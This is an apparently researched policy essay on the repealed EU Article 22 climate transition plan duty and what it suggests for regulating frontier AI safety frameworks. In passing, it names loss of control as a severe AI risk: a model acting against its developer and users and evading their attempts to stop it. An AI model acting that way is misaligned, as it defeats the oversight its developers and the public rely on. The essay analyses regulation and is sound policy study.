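# Mandatory climate transition plans as a template for corporate AI risk plans

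## What a corporate transition plan is and why it is compared with AI safety plans

A corporate climate transition plan is a company's published plan for changing its business to fit a climate goal. It normally contains targets for cutting emissions, the actions meant to achieve them, the funding for those actions, and the managers or directors responsible for the result. In 2024 the European Union required very large companies to adopt such a plan and carry it out. It repealed the requirement in February 2026, before it had applied to any company. Developers of the most capable AI models also publish plans for severe risks, and a few legislatures now require them to. In both cases, the main legal question is whether the law can make a company plan against a harm that lies mostly in the future and hold the company to its plan.

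Most company reporting covers the past year. A transition plan makes a company answerable for what it intends to do, which *International practices in climate transition plan reporting* (2025) describes as a move towards "forward-looking accountability". *Who is Planning for Net Zero?* (Gupta, Lecavalier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes transition planning, the process inside an organisation, from the plan it produces. The plan can commit managers to a long-term course, inform investors and regulators, and give shareholders or campaign groups a standard to hold the company to later. Its success also depends on public policy, technology and infrastructure that the company does not control. There are few past AI disasters to learn from, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence for policy should include prediction as well as observed harm.

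### The climate terms

Companies count their greenhouse gas emissions in three scopes. For a carmaker, scope 1 covers the fuel it burns in its own factories and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from making the steel to the petrol customers burn over the life of the car. For carmakers and oil companies, scope 3 is by far the largest and the hardest to measure and control, because others produce those emissions.

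In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so warming depends roughly on the total amount people have ever emitted. Any temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit with a given chance of staying under the limit. A decarbonisation pathway spreads that budget over the years. If the budget equalled ten years of emissions at the current rate, the world could emit at that rate for ten years and then stop abruptly, or it could cut emissions in a straight line to zero over twenty years.

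Many companies have made a net-zero pledge, which Welton's *Neutralizing the Atmosphere* defines as a promise that by a set date, typically around 2050, they will counterbalance any carbon they emit by capturing an equal amount from the air. Net zero is a goal for the whole world, and the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Net Zero Governance Conveyor Belt* points out that it still has to be translated into goals for individual countries, sectors and companies. Arithmetic alone does not settle how much of the remaining carbon budget belongs to one cement firm.

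The EU put its transition plan requirement in a directive, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD). A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets them choose how. Each state must write the directive into national law by a deadline, a step called transposition, and the European Commission can take states that fail to do so to court. Companies generally have no obligations under a directive until their state has transposed it. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies to companies directly.

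### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, answer biology questions and operate a computer, and its developer often discovers what it can do only by testing it. Statutes usually identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, because a developer can count these operations before anyone knows what the model can do.

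The severe risks are misuse and loss of control. A person with little expertise might use a model to build a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack computer networks. A model might also act against the wishes of its developer and users and evade their attempts to stop it. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; major crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits autonomously; and evasion of control. It applies to harm on the scale of about fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

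A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out which of these risks a developer tests for, at what levels it acts, and what it then does. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds recurring parts including capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for new safeguards), protection of the model's weights against theft, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for halting deployment. The central promise is that if a model can do X, the developer will do Y, with no date attached. In November 2025 the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, over half of them that year. Many of the measures were voluntary, and the update cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary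 commitments unevenly, with the weakest record on the security of model weights.

### Three ways to regulate

A government that wants safer meat can prescribe the equipment a plant uses, limit the bacteria allowed in its product, or require the plant to work out where contamination might enter and how to stop it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call these technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation. They tie the first to the stage at which a firm acts, the second to the stage at which it produces outputs, and the third to the stage at which it plans.

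In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture adopted rules requiring meat and poultry plants to write safety plans. Its inspectors had examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes, and laboratory results could arrive after perishable meat had left the plant. Each plant now lists the hazards at every stage of processing, finds the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point, and writes down what it will do when a reading passes the limit. A frontier safety framework has much the same structure, with a capability threshold in place of the limit.

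Coglianese and Lazer choose among the approaches based on how easily a regulator can measure the harm and how much firms differ or change. If the regulator can cheaply measure the harm, or something closely correlated with it, a performance standard works and lets firms find the cheapest method. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe the technology. The case for mandatory planning is strongest when measurement is hard and firms are varied or changing, because firms then know far more than the government about their own risks.

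The test only partly supports transition plans for climate. Coglianese and Lazer themselves use carbon dioxide as an example of an output that is easy to assess, because a regulator can calculate it from inputs. For scope 1 emissions, a tax or a cap looks simpler than a plan. The case for planning is stronger for scope 3 emissions and for investments such as a new blast furnace, which will emit for decades. Frontier AI easily meets the measurement part of the test, because there is no agreed measure of how much catastrophic risk a developer creates. It meets the other part only because the technology changes quickly. The developers are few and build broadly similar systems, but a safeguard that the law prescribed this year could be obsolete the next.

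The legal requirements needed then depend on the firm's own incentives, which Coglianese and Lazer set out in a small model. In it, C is the cost of planning and M is the firm's net payoff from carrying out its plan. The firm learns M only after planning; beforehand it has an expectation, E(M). The government can set an expected penalty, P1, for not planning and another, P2, for planning but not following through.

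| Does planning pay for the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: E(M) > C | Yes: M > 0 | Nothing | Voluntary environmental management schemes |
| No: E(M) < C | Yes: M > 0 | Planning | Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes: E(M) > C | No: M < 0 | Implementation, with planning open to inspection | Firms that look for savings and find costs |
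| No: E(M) < C | No: M < 0 | Planning and implementation | Food safety plans |

Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom row is probably the most common case. Transition plans and AI safety plans mostly belong there too, because deep emissions cuts and delayed model releases both cost the firm money it does not recover. A firm in that row will carry out a loss-making plan only if the loss is smaller than P2, so it will not carry out the plan if the penalty is weak or the chance of detection is small.

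The model also implies that firms may avoid planning if they must carry out any plan they make but don't have to make one. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million. E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a measure that helps only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to take at a cost of $2 million. E(M) drops to minus $100,000, and the firm prefers not to plan. An AI developer that had to act on any dangerous ability it found, but didn't have to test for one, would have the same incentive not to test.

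Planning mandates are hard to enforce. Regulators must decide how specific the required contents should be, whether to approve plans in advance, and who checks them afterwards. Vague criteria are easy to evade, while very detailed ones remove the flexibility that justified the approach. Regulators can also lack expertise, as happened in US meat inspection. Coglianese and Lazer cite a government audit in which officials at two large inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The inspectors on site could judge whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was good. A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read, though it would still be difficult to find staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of large developers under SB 53 at roughly five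 to eight, against more than 25,000 facilities under the federal chemical safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer studied.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) later applied the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, arguing that fixed rules suit AI badly because its uses, designs and harms vary widely and change quickly. A ban on racial variables, for instance, does little if a model can infer race from postcodes. Performance tests make sense for a narrow product such as an AI-assisted brake, but much less for a general-purpose model. Coglianese and Crum would have firms identify possible failures, adopt procedures against them, test, and revise. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the documents. Regulators could also set narrow prescriptive rules, such as a required response when a user asks a chatbot about self-harm.

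Their argument from variety covers everything from film recommendations to self-driving cars, so it is weaker for a handful of frontier developers than for AI as a whole. Their argument from rapid change still applies in full. They also concede that the approach's main weakness is that, without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" when producing the required analyses.

### Four duties: disclose, adopt, carry out, achieve

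People who speak of "mandatory transition plans" may mean any of four duties, and the differences decide what a company can be liable for.

A duty to disclose obliges a company to report a transition plan if it has one. IFRS S2, the international standard for climate reporting, imposes this duty but does not require a company to have a plan (Canada Climate Law Initiative, 2025).

Under a duty to adopt, a company must have a plan with certain contents but need not carry it out. The Massachusetts toxics law, for example, requires an authorised planner to certify each plan but does not require the firm to follow it. Many firms follow their plans anyway because planning helps them find savings.

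If a company has a duty to carry out its transition plan, failing to act on the plan is also a breach. Canada's bank supervisor tells federally regulated financial institutions to "develop and implement" a climate transition plan, and the CSDDD as adopted in 2024 also required both adoption and implementation. Lawyers usually treat such a duty as an obligation of means, which requires a defined level of effort, so a company does not break the law merely by missing its goal.

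A duty to achieve the plan's targets is an obligation of result, which means a company that misses a target is in breach unless it has an excuse. This is a performance standard rather than management-based regulation, and an unusual one because the company may have written it. Unless a regulator also controls the target, the company has a strong incentive to set a low one.

Gupta and colleagues call the EU requirement "arguably the only regulation globally requiring corporate transition planning". Given the Canadian rule, this seems to hold only for requirements on companies in general, outside finance. Gupta and colleagues also count 142 policies on transition planning that target corporations, in 33 jurisdictions, but that count includes policies that only recommend a plan or require its disclosure.

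### Who has made the comparison

Several writers have drawn lessons for AI from climate policy, but mostly from parts of it other than transition plans. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable permits for training compute, under which developers that show stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same computation. In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, the climate finance adviser Dan Firger draws lessons for shareholders and warns that AI has no equivalent of greenhouse gas emissions around which to organise their demands. Christoph considers compute an even better measure than carbon, but grants that "compute is not harm". That concession is important under Coglianese and Lazer's test, because a cap on compute works as a performance standard only to the extent that compute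 tracks danger. Where it does not, the case for requiring plans applies again.

Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* stresses a difference in timing: the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within years. The closest thing to borrowing transition plans for AI is a project of the nonprofit Partnership on AI. According to ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm*, the group is working on a standard for how companies manage and report AI risks. It takes the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures as its model, so the project relates only to the duty to disclose. BIICL's *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* examines how the due diligence duties in those two EU laws overlap. None of these sources treats the transition plan itself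 as a model for AI law, and no published proposal to do so has surfaced, so the comparison has to be built directly from the law on transition plans and the law on AI.

### Main dates

- December 2015: governments adopt the Paris Agreement.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety framework.
- May 2024: AI companies at a summit in Seoul promise frameworks by February 2025, as *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) records.
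- 13 June 2024: the EU adopts both the CSDDD and the AI Act.
- February 2025: the European Commission proposes to cut back the CSDDD in its Omnibus I package.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, in force from 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review.
- February 2026: the EU repeals the transition plan duty.
- August 2026: the policy group ARI (2026) counts three US states with frontier safety framework statutes.

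## What Article 22 of the EU due diligence directive required, and how binding it was

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is mostly a law about supply chains. It requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their business partners, and to act on what they find. Article 22 of the 2024 text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), dealt with climate change separately. It required member states to make companies "adopt and put into effect a transition plan for climate change mitigation".

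Lawyers disagreed about how much of Article 22 a company could leave undone without breaking the law. ClientEarth's *The Omnibus I Negotiations in light of the ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2025), a briefing by an environmental law group that wanted to keep the article, calls it a cornerstone of the directive. Buser's *Protecting the climate through EU supply chain legislation* (2024) calls it a "soft provision". Negotiators agreed in December 2025 to eliminate the requirement (Preferred by Nature, 2025), so no court or authority ever had to settle the question.

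### Companies covered

Article 22 applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide net turnover above €450 million in two consecutive financial years. It also applied to the parent of a group if the group as a whole passed both thresholds. For franchisors and licensors, the turnover threshold was €80 million if they also earned more than €22.5 million in royalties from agreements in the EU.

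For most foreign companies, only turnover inside the EU counted, and the threshold was again €450 million. A Japanese manufacturer that sold €500 million of goods in the EU needed a transition plan even if it had no factory there. Article 22 did not limit that plan to the company's EU business.

Banks and insurers also had to have plans, though investment funds did not. The transition plan duty demanded more of banks than the rest of the directive did. *Corporate Environmental Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van Den Berghe, Mautray and colleagues, 2024) points out that the due diligence rules did not cover what a bank's customers do with its money, while the plan duty applied to the financial sector in full. A bank's scope 3 emissions include those of the businesses it finances, which usually far exceed the emissions from its offices.

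### The goal of the plan

A company's plan had to aim to ensure, "through best efforts", that its business model and strategy were compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C, the stricter of the two limits in the Paris Agreement. The plan also had to aim for compatibility with the European Climate Law, which commits the EU to cut emissions by at least 55% by 2030 and to reach climate neutrality by 2050.

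The test applied to a company's whole business model, not only its current emissions. An oil company that ran its rigs on wind power but planned to sell more oil every year would have had trouble meeting it. Article 22 also mentioned a company's exposure to coal, oil and gas, but the sentence is so clumsily drafted that it is unclear what the company must do about it.

ClientEarth argues that an assessor can judge whether one company is compatible with a global limit by comparing it with an established decarbonisation pathway, such as the International Energy Agency's Net Zero Emissions scenario. Buser is more doubtful, because the Paris Agreement and the EU climate law set goals for states. A state could stay within its carbon budget by closing coal power stations first and letting steel and aviation cut emissions later. On that view, a steelmaker whose emissions barely fall for ten years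 might still be part of an economy that meets the goal.

Buser made this argument against a rejected European Parliament amendment that would have required emissions cuts under the directive's general due diligence rules, but it also applies to Article 22. A pathway for the steel sector would partly answer the argument by letting steel cut emissions more slowly than electricity, but someone would still have to choose the pathway because Article 22 didn't name one. The Commission had until July 2027 to publish practical guidance on transition plans.

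### The required contents

Each plan had to set targets for 2030 and every five years after that up to 2050, based on "conclusive scientific evidence". Recital 73, one of the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers explain the directive's purpose, defines this as evidence that has independent scientific validation and is consistent with the 1.5 °C limit as defined by the UN's climate science panel (reprinted in EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)71*, 2024).

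The targets had to include absolute cuts in scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions only "where appropriate". An absolute target limits total emissions. A company might prefer an intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of output. For example, a steelmaker that produces 5 million tonnes of steel and emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each emits 10 million tonnes in total. If it cuts its intensity by 20%, to 1.6 tonnes, and raises production by 30%, to 6.5 million tonnes, it meets a 20% intensity target, but its total emissions rise to 10.4 million tonnes. Van Den Berghe and colleagues wanted national laws to specify that every plan must include emission reduction targets for all three scopes, whether or not the targets were absolute.

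A plan also had to describe the company's main ways of cutting emissions and the actions it intended to take, including new technology and changes to its products where appropriate. It had to explain and quantify the investment and funding behind those actions. This spending information was probably the most useful requirement for anyone checking up on a company, because a target for 2040 can't be tested for years, but if a company has promised to spend €1.5 billion by 2029, people can check in 2028 whether it has started.

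Finally, the plan had to describe the role of the company's boards, and a description was enough. The Commission had first proposed linking directors' variable pay to the planning requirements, but Buser reports that this proposal was dropped after member states objected.

Every twelve months the company had to update the plan and describe its progress towards the targets. Article 22 did not expressly ban lowering a target in an update. A company that lowered one would have needed to argue that the weaker plan still aimed at compatibility with 1.5 °C, which would have become harder with each reduction.

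### Reporting a plan counted as adopting one

Many of these companies already had to report on climate under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which requires only disclosure. To spare companies from preparing two plans, the European Union specified in Article 22 that a company that reported a transition plan under the CSRD would be "deemed to have complied" with the obligation to adopt one. A subsidiary could rely on the plan its parent reported.

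The rule covered only the duty to adopt a plan, so a company that had reported one still had to put it into effect. EU Monitor's text of recital 73 states this and adds that the company must also keep the plan updated. Recitals can't create duties on their own, but this one agrees with the plain wording of the article, so the point seems fairly secure. Van Den Berghe and colleagues likewise describe an "independent obligation to implement".

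Article 22 doesn't settle whether reporting a weak plan would have been enough to comply. Suppose a company reported a plan with a vague target and no investment figures. An authority might object that the plan lacked required contents. The company could reply that it had met the obligation to adopt a plan by reporting one. The authority's best answer would be that the deeming rule protected only plans reported in accordance with the CSRD, and that this one fell short of the CSRD's standards. The outcome would have depended on how strict those reporting standards were.

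### Obligations of means and obligations of result

The distinction between obligations of means and of result comes from civil law countries, where the law rests mainly on codes. A seller who agrees to deliver 100 tonnes of steel has an obligation of result, and is in breach if the steel does not arrive. A surgeon has an obligation of means, and owes the patient competent and attentive care but not a cure. The French jurist René Demogue set out the modern form of the distinction in the 1920s, and France's highest civil court applied it to doctors in 1936.

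The distinction largely decides who has to prove what. If the steel doesn't arrive, the buyer only has to show that it is missing, and the seller must then prove an excuse, such as an unforeseeable event beyond its control. A patient who isn't cured must show that the surgeon did something wrong. Anyone challenging a climate plan has a similar burden, and it is considerable because the evidence of how hard a company tried is mostly inside the company.

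ClientEarth reads Article 22 as imposing an obligation of result to adopt a plan and an obligation of conduct, also called an obligation of means, to put it into effect. In recital 73, the lawmakers described the requirements as a whole as "an obligation of means and not of results". ClientEarth's division still makes sense, because a company controls whether it writes a plan and could hardly defend having none by saying that it had tried. Cutting emissions depends partly on power grids, suppliers and customers.

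The same recital explains "best efforts" in weaker terms than the phrase suggests. Companies should strive to reach their targets, but "specific circumstances" may prevent them from doing so "where this is no longer reasonable". Anyone judging a company should also consider its progress and the complexity of the transition. ClientEarth, citing recital 73, reads best efforts as a duty to explore and use all reasonable and available means, short of unrealistic sacrifices. But those words aren't in the recital, which focuses more on reasons for excusing a company than on what it must do. The 2024 standard may therefore have been weaker than its supporters believed.

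A company can still breach an obligation of means. The best evidence is how the directive treated its other duties. Recital 19 described the main due diligence obligations as also being obligations of means, because no company can guarantee that a supplier will never cause harm. The directive nonetheless provided for fines when companies broke those obligations, and for damages when a company negligently failed to prevent or end harm.

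ClientEarth adds an argument from international law. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate duties, many of which are duties of conduct. The court held that duties of conduct require states to use "all means at their disposal". Passing a policy isn't enough; the policy must also be capable of producing real cuts. The opinion doesn't directly govern companies, but it shows that judges are willing to treat a duty of conduct as demanding and won't accept a document alone as proof of effort.

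Buser's objection is that a breach would have been hard to establish, not that it was impossible, because Article 22 gave companies so much leeway. The article qualified the absolute targets with "where appropriate" and the overall goal with "aims to ensure, through best efforts", and the recital excused missed targets. There is also no settled professional standard for how hard a cement company should try to decarbonise, whereas a court can ask other surgeons what a competent surgeon would have done. A court could draw on some security practice to judge whether an AI developer had tried hard enough to prevent the theft of a model, but it would have very little to draw on for loss of control.

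### Who could have enforced it

Each member state had to appoint an independent supervisory authority with the power to order a company to stop an infringement, impose a fine, and take interim measures if severe harm was imminent. States had to set the maximum fine at no less than 5% of the company's worldwide net turnover. A company that failed to pay would also face a public statement naming it and describing what it had done.

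Anyone with objective reasons to think a company was breaking the rules could also submit a "substantiated concern" to the authority, which had to assess it and answer with reasons. A person or group with a legitimate interest could then ask a court to review the authority's decision, or its failure to make one.

Article 25 gave authorities a narrower role in supervising transition plans than in enforcing the due diligence duties. For the due diligence duties, it gave them the power to demand information and carry out investigations. For transition plans, it required them to supervise "the adoption and design" of the plan but did not mention whether the company carried it out.

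Van Den Berghe and colleagues take this to mean that an authority could check whether a company had a plan with the required contents, but not whether the company was following it. They warn that this could turn plans into "mere greenwashing tools". Buser similarly reads the article as obliging companies to carry out their plans without obliging any member state to check that they did. If an AI law copied this, the regulator could confirm that a developer's safety framework contained capability thresholds and a promise to test for them, but might have no power to find out whether the developer ran the tests.

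Other parts of the directive support a wider reading. Article 24 required authorities to supervise compliance with the national rules made under Article 22, and it did not exclude the duty to put a plan into effect. A separate paragraph of Article 25 allowed an authority to investigate a possible breach of any national rule made under the directive. The provisions on public concerns and fines were equally broad. On this reading, an authority could have opened a case if it learned from an annual update that a company had abandoned its plan.

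Recital 73 suggests that Article 25 set only a minimum, because it requires authorities "to at least supervise" the adoption and design of transition plans. That would explain why the directive mentioned those two things even if authorities already had full powers over the plans. Buser concludes that a member state could have gone further. Van Den Berghe and colleagues conclude the same, and urged states to give their authorities power to investigate implementation. The most demanding part of Article 22 would therefore probably have been more binding in some countries than in others. Inspectors might have asked one steelmaker about a furnace it had not built, while a competitor across the border had only its paperwork checked.

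Private lawsuits under the directive itself would have done little to enforce transition plans. Article 29 gave people a right to compensation when a company intentionally or negligently failed to meet its obligations under Articles 10 and 11, which concern preventing and ending harm in the supply chain, but it did not mention Article 22. A farmer whose land had flooded, for example, could not have used Article 29 to sue a company for ignoring its transition plan.

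The farmer probably couldn't have relied on the supply chain duties instead. Van Den Berghe and colleagues seem to leave this route open, since they argue that having a transition plan doesn't discharge a company's due diligence duties on climate-related harm. Buser thinks it was closed, and that view is more convincing because Parliament tried and failed to add climate change to the due diligence rules. The annex listing the relevant environmental treaties also includes no climate treaty. It does prohibit "measurable environmental degradation" that harms people, but a claimant would have to connect one company's emissions to a particular injury, which is extremely difficult. However, Article 29 left national liability law unchanged, so claimants could still bring cases like the one Dutch campaigners brought against Shell.

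### The Council's June 2025 version

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, drafted a weaker Article 22 as its position for the Omnibus I negotiations. Several governments wanted to delete the article and several others wanted to keep it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) presents the draft as a compromise between them.

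| | 2024 directive | Council draft, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Adopt the plan and put it into effect | Adopt a plan that outlines implementing actions |
| Effort | Best efforts | Reasonable efforts |
| Relation to the climate goal | Compatible with it | Contributes to it |
| Targets, actions, funding, role of boards | The plan "shall contain" them | The plan "may contain" them |
| What authorities supervise | Adoption and design, at least | Adoption |
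| Start | When the directive applies | Optional for the first two years |

The Council defined reasonable efforts as the reasonable steps that a diligent person would take to achieve the targets in the plan. Anyone applying the test would consider industry best practices, the effectiveness of the company's actions, and proportionality. A company would not have to make every possible effort.

In many cases the two standards would give the same answer. Both are obligations of means, and both let a company miss a target when reaching it is no longer reasonable. As the Council of the EU pointed out, recital 73 already described best efforts this way. The standards would differ most after a company's first method had failed. Under best efforts, the company would have to keep looking for alternatives until only unreasonable ones remained, whereas under reasonable efforts it could stop when a diligent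 competitor would. ClientEarth objects to measuring companies against their own industry, because current practice in most industries falls well short of what the 1.5 °C limit requires. The Council's wording referred to best practices rather than average ones, but a steelmaker would still be measured against the leading steelmakers, even if they too fell short of what the limit requires.

Replacing "compatible" with "contribute" would probably have mattered more. The Council argued that individual companies find it hard to translate a global goal into steps for their own business, which is close to Buser's point. ClientEarth answers that almost any reduction contributes to the goal. Suppose an electricity company replaces a coal plant that emits 1 Mt a year with a gas plant that emits 0.4 Mt a year and will run until 2055. The company has contributed to limiting warming, but if the pathway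 for electricity reaches zero in 2040, the new plant will be incompatible with it for fifteen years. ClientEarth also expects that oil and gas companies would have argued that complying with the EU's emissions trading system was a sufficient contribution.

The Council also wanted authorities to assess a plan on the information available when the company adopted or updated it. They could not call the plan inadequate because of later events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen or factors outside the company's control. This seems fair to companies that plan honestly, and the annual update limits the protection, because the company has to take account of what it has since learned in each new version. The rule would excuse much more in a field where the facts change every few months. An AI developer that updated its plan once a year could spend most of that year relying on a forecast that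 its own test results had made out of date.

The draft dropped the duty to carry out the plan, yet it defined reasonable efforts by the steps a diligent person would take to achieve the plan's targets. Taking those steps means carrying out at least some of the plan. ClientEarth complained that companies would not know whether they had to implement their plans at all, or whether a few actions would be enough.

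### An example: a steelmaker misses its target

Suppose Article 22 had applied from 2026 to a steelmaker with a turnover of €4 billion and emissions of 10 Mt a year. Its plan sets a target of 7 Mt for 2030. Replacing a coal-fired blast furnace with a new hydrogen furnace will save 2.5 Mt, and using more scrap will save another 0.5 Mt. The new furnace costs €1.5 billion, which the board is due to approve in 2026 under the plan.

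In one scenario, the board approves the investment and the company finishes the furnace on time. In 2029 the hydrogen supplier cancels its project. The furnace can run on natural gas, but then it saves only 1.5 Mt, so the company emits 8 Mt in 2030. A second supplier offers enough hydrogen to save a further 0.5 Mt for an extra €60 million a year, but the company declines.

In the other version, hydrogen is available but the board never approves the furnace. The company uses more scrap, as promised, and emits 9.5 Mt.

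| Standard | The hydrogen supply fails (8 Mt) | The board never approves the furnace (9.5 Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation of result | Breach, unless the supplier's failure is a valid excuse | Breach |
| 2024 text: carry out the plan with best efforts | No breach for missing the target; possibly a breach for refusing the second supplier | Breach, unless the investment had become unreasonable |
| Council draft: adopt a plan, with reasonable efforts | No breach | Probably no breach, unless the company never meant to carry out the plan |

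Under the 2024 text, the first company is excused for the cancelled project, but not automatically for what it did next. The second supplier's hydrogen costs €120 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. If the company earns €300 million a year, the extra cost would take a fifth of its profit. Under ClientEarth's reading of best efforts, a court would have to decide whether this was an unrealistic sacrifice. Under the Council's standard, the court would ask whether a diligent steelmaker would pay, and if no competitor was paying that much, the company would almost certainly win.

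An authority might also look at the original plan. If the steelmaker knew in 2026 that the hydrogen supplier had no financing, the risk was foreseeable, and relying on that supplier alone was poor planning even under the Council's rule against hindsight.

The second company has a much weaker case under the 2024 text, because nothing outside the company stopped it from building the furnace. It might have a defence if the cost had doubled or demand for its steel had collapsed, since recital 73 allows for targets that are no longer reasonable. If the board simply preferred to pay a dividend, the company did not use its best efforts. Under the Council's draft, the company may have had to do no more than adopt a plan and outline its actions, which it did. Because the plan's contents were optional, it could also have left out the €1.5 billion, and outsiders would have had no promise to compare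 with its conduct.

An authority that checked only adoption and design would have approved both companies' plans in 2026, because the plans were identical. The difference would first appear in the annual updates, when one company reported construction and the other did not. If the authority then had the power to act, and the state had set the lowest permitted maximum fine, the authority could fine the second company up to €200 million (5% of its turnover).

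That might not change the board's mind. Suppose the furnace would lose the company €300 million over its lifetime. A fine of €200 million would cost less even if it were certain, and if the chance of receiving it is one in four, the expected fine is only €50 million. With a penalty this weak, the company would leave the furnace unbuilt, as Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts. An order to build it, with further fines for disobeying, would be harder to ignore. The directive gave authorities a general power to order companies to act, but they could have used it here only if the wider reading of Article 24 was correct or if national law went beyond the minimum.

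## How the EU repealed the transition plan duty

The EU removed both the obligation to adopt a transition plan and the obligation to carry it out. The European Parliament and Council of the EU did this in *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), where they wrote "Article 22 is deleted". A common account holds that companies must still have a plan but need not carry it out, which was only the European Commission's first proposal. Even specialists have described the change inconsistently. ClientEarth's *CSDDD after the Omnibus I* (2026), published five days before the directive was signed, lists the change as the deletion of the obligation to implement plans, though its advice to companies correctly mentions that the obligation to adopt one has gone too.

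### The four steps

The Commission published its proposal on 26 February 2025. According to ClientEarth, the proposal would have deleted the words "put into effect" and required each plan to include "implementing actions" instead. A company would still have had to write down what it planned to do, but Article 22 would no longer have required it to carry out the plan. The Commission said it wanted to align the wording of Article 22 with the reporting directive, the CSRD. This is a weak reason, because a reporting law does not need to require companies to carry out their plans.

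The Commission promised to keep "a clear obligation to adopt" a transition plan, and the law firm Ashurst pointed out that companies still had to produce one. Agence Europe's *European Commission cuts back on sustainability regulations* quotes Commissioner Teresa Ribera as saying of the package, "None of this undermines the green objectives".

The Commission separately proposed a delay, which the Council adopted on 14 April 2025. This moved the earliest date on which any company would have needed a plan from July 2027 to July 2028.

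In June 2025, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2025) kept the obligation to adopt a plan but made its detailed contents optional. It also moved the start of the whole directive to July 2029 and made plans voluntary for the first two years, so no company would have needed one before July 2031. By then, the date of the 2030 target, the first that Article 22 required, would have passed. Supervisory authorities would have been limited to checking that a plan existed, though they would also have had to be able to advise any company that asked about its design or implementation.

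The Council still thought the obligation was worth having. It pointed out that the CSRD does not require companies to adopt a plan, and that the plans required by other EU laws either cover single industrial sites or deal with the financial risks to a bank or insurer.

Parliament went further. After its members had rejected an earlier compromise on the package, it adopted a position on 13 November 2025 that deleted Article 22. The negotiators accepted the deletion in December. Member states' representatives confirmed the deal on 10 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2025), and the European Parliament (2025) adopted the text on 16 December. The Council approved it on 24 February 2026. The directive appeared in the Official Journal on 26 February 2026, exactly a year after the Commission's proposal.

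| | Commission, February 2025 | Council, June 2025 | Parliament, November 2025, and final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a plan | Required | Required after two voluntary years | Not required |
| Carry out the plan | Wording deleted; plan must include implementing actions | Wording deleted; plan must outline implementing actions | Not required |
| Detailed contents | Mandatory | Optional | None |
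| First compulsory plans | July 2028 | July 2031 | Never |

The rest of the due diligence directive survived in a weaker form. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, starting in July 2029. Member states must cap fines at 3% of turnover, whereas the 2024 text required a maximum of at least 5%. In its first review, due in July 2031, the Commission must consider whether to cover smaller companies again. However, the institutions deleted the instruction to review the rules on transition plans, so nothing in the directive requires the Commission to revisit the subject.

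### The reasons given in recital 47

Parliament and the Council explained the repeal in the two sentences of recital 47. They wrote that the provisions on transition plans "have been deemed to be disproportionate", particularly because of the administrative burden on companies and supervisory authorities, and that the provisions could lead to legal uncertainty. The recital contains no cost estimate and doesn't identify who found the provisions disproportionate.

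The administrative burden on companies was probably small. Reporting a plan under the CSRD already counted as adopting one, and the Commission stated in February 2025 that companies covered by both directives did not have to report anything extra under the CSDDD. Companies without a plan would have had to write one, but the institutions had just limited the directive to the very largest companies, on the grounds that these have "the greatest resources to implement due diligence diligently". A company with the resources to investigate its supply chain could presumably also write a climate plan.

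Under Article 22, carrying out the plan cost more than writing it. Writing a plan costs a steelmaker almost nothing compared with replacing a blast furnace. But replacing a furnace is an investment, not an administrative burden, and the Commission and the Council had both already offered to delete the words that required companies to carry out their plans. By December 2025 the negotiators were choosing between no obligation and an obligation to produce a document that many of these companies would be describing in their annual reports anyway.

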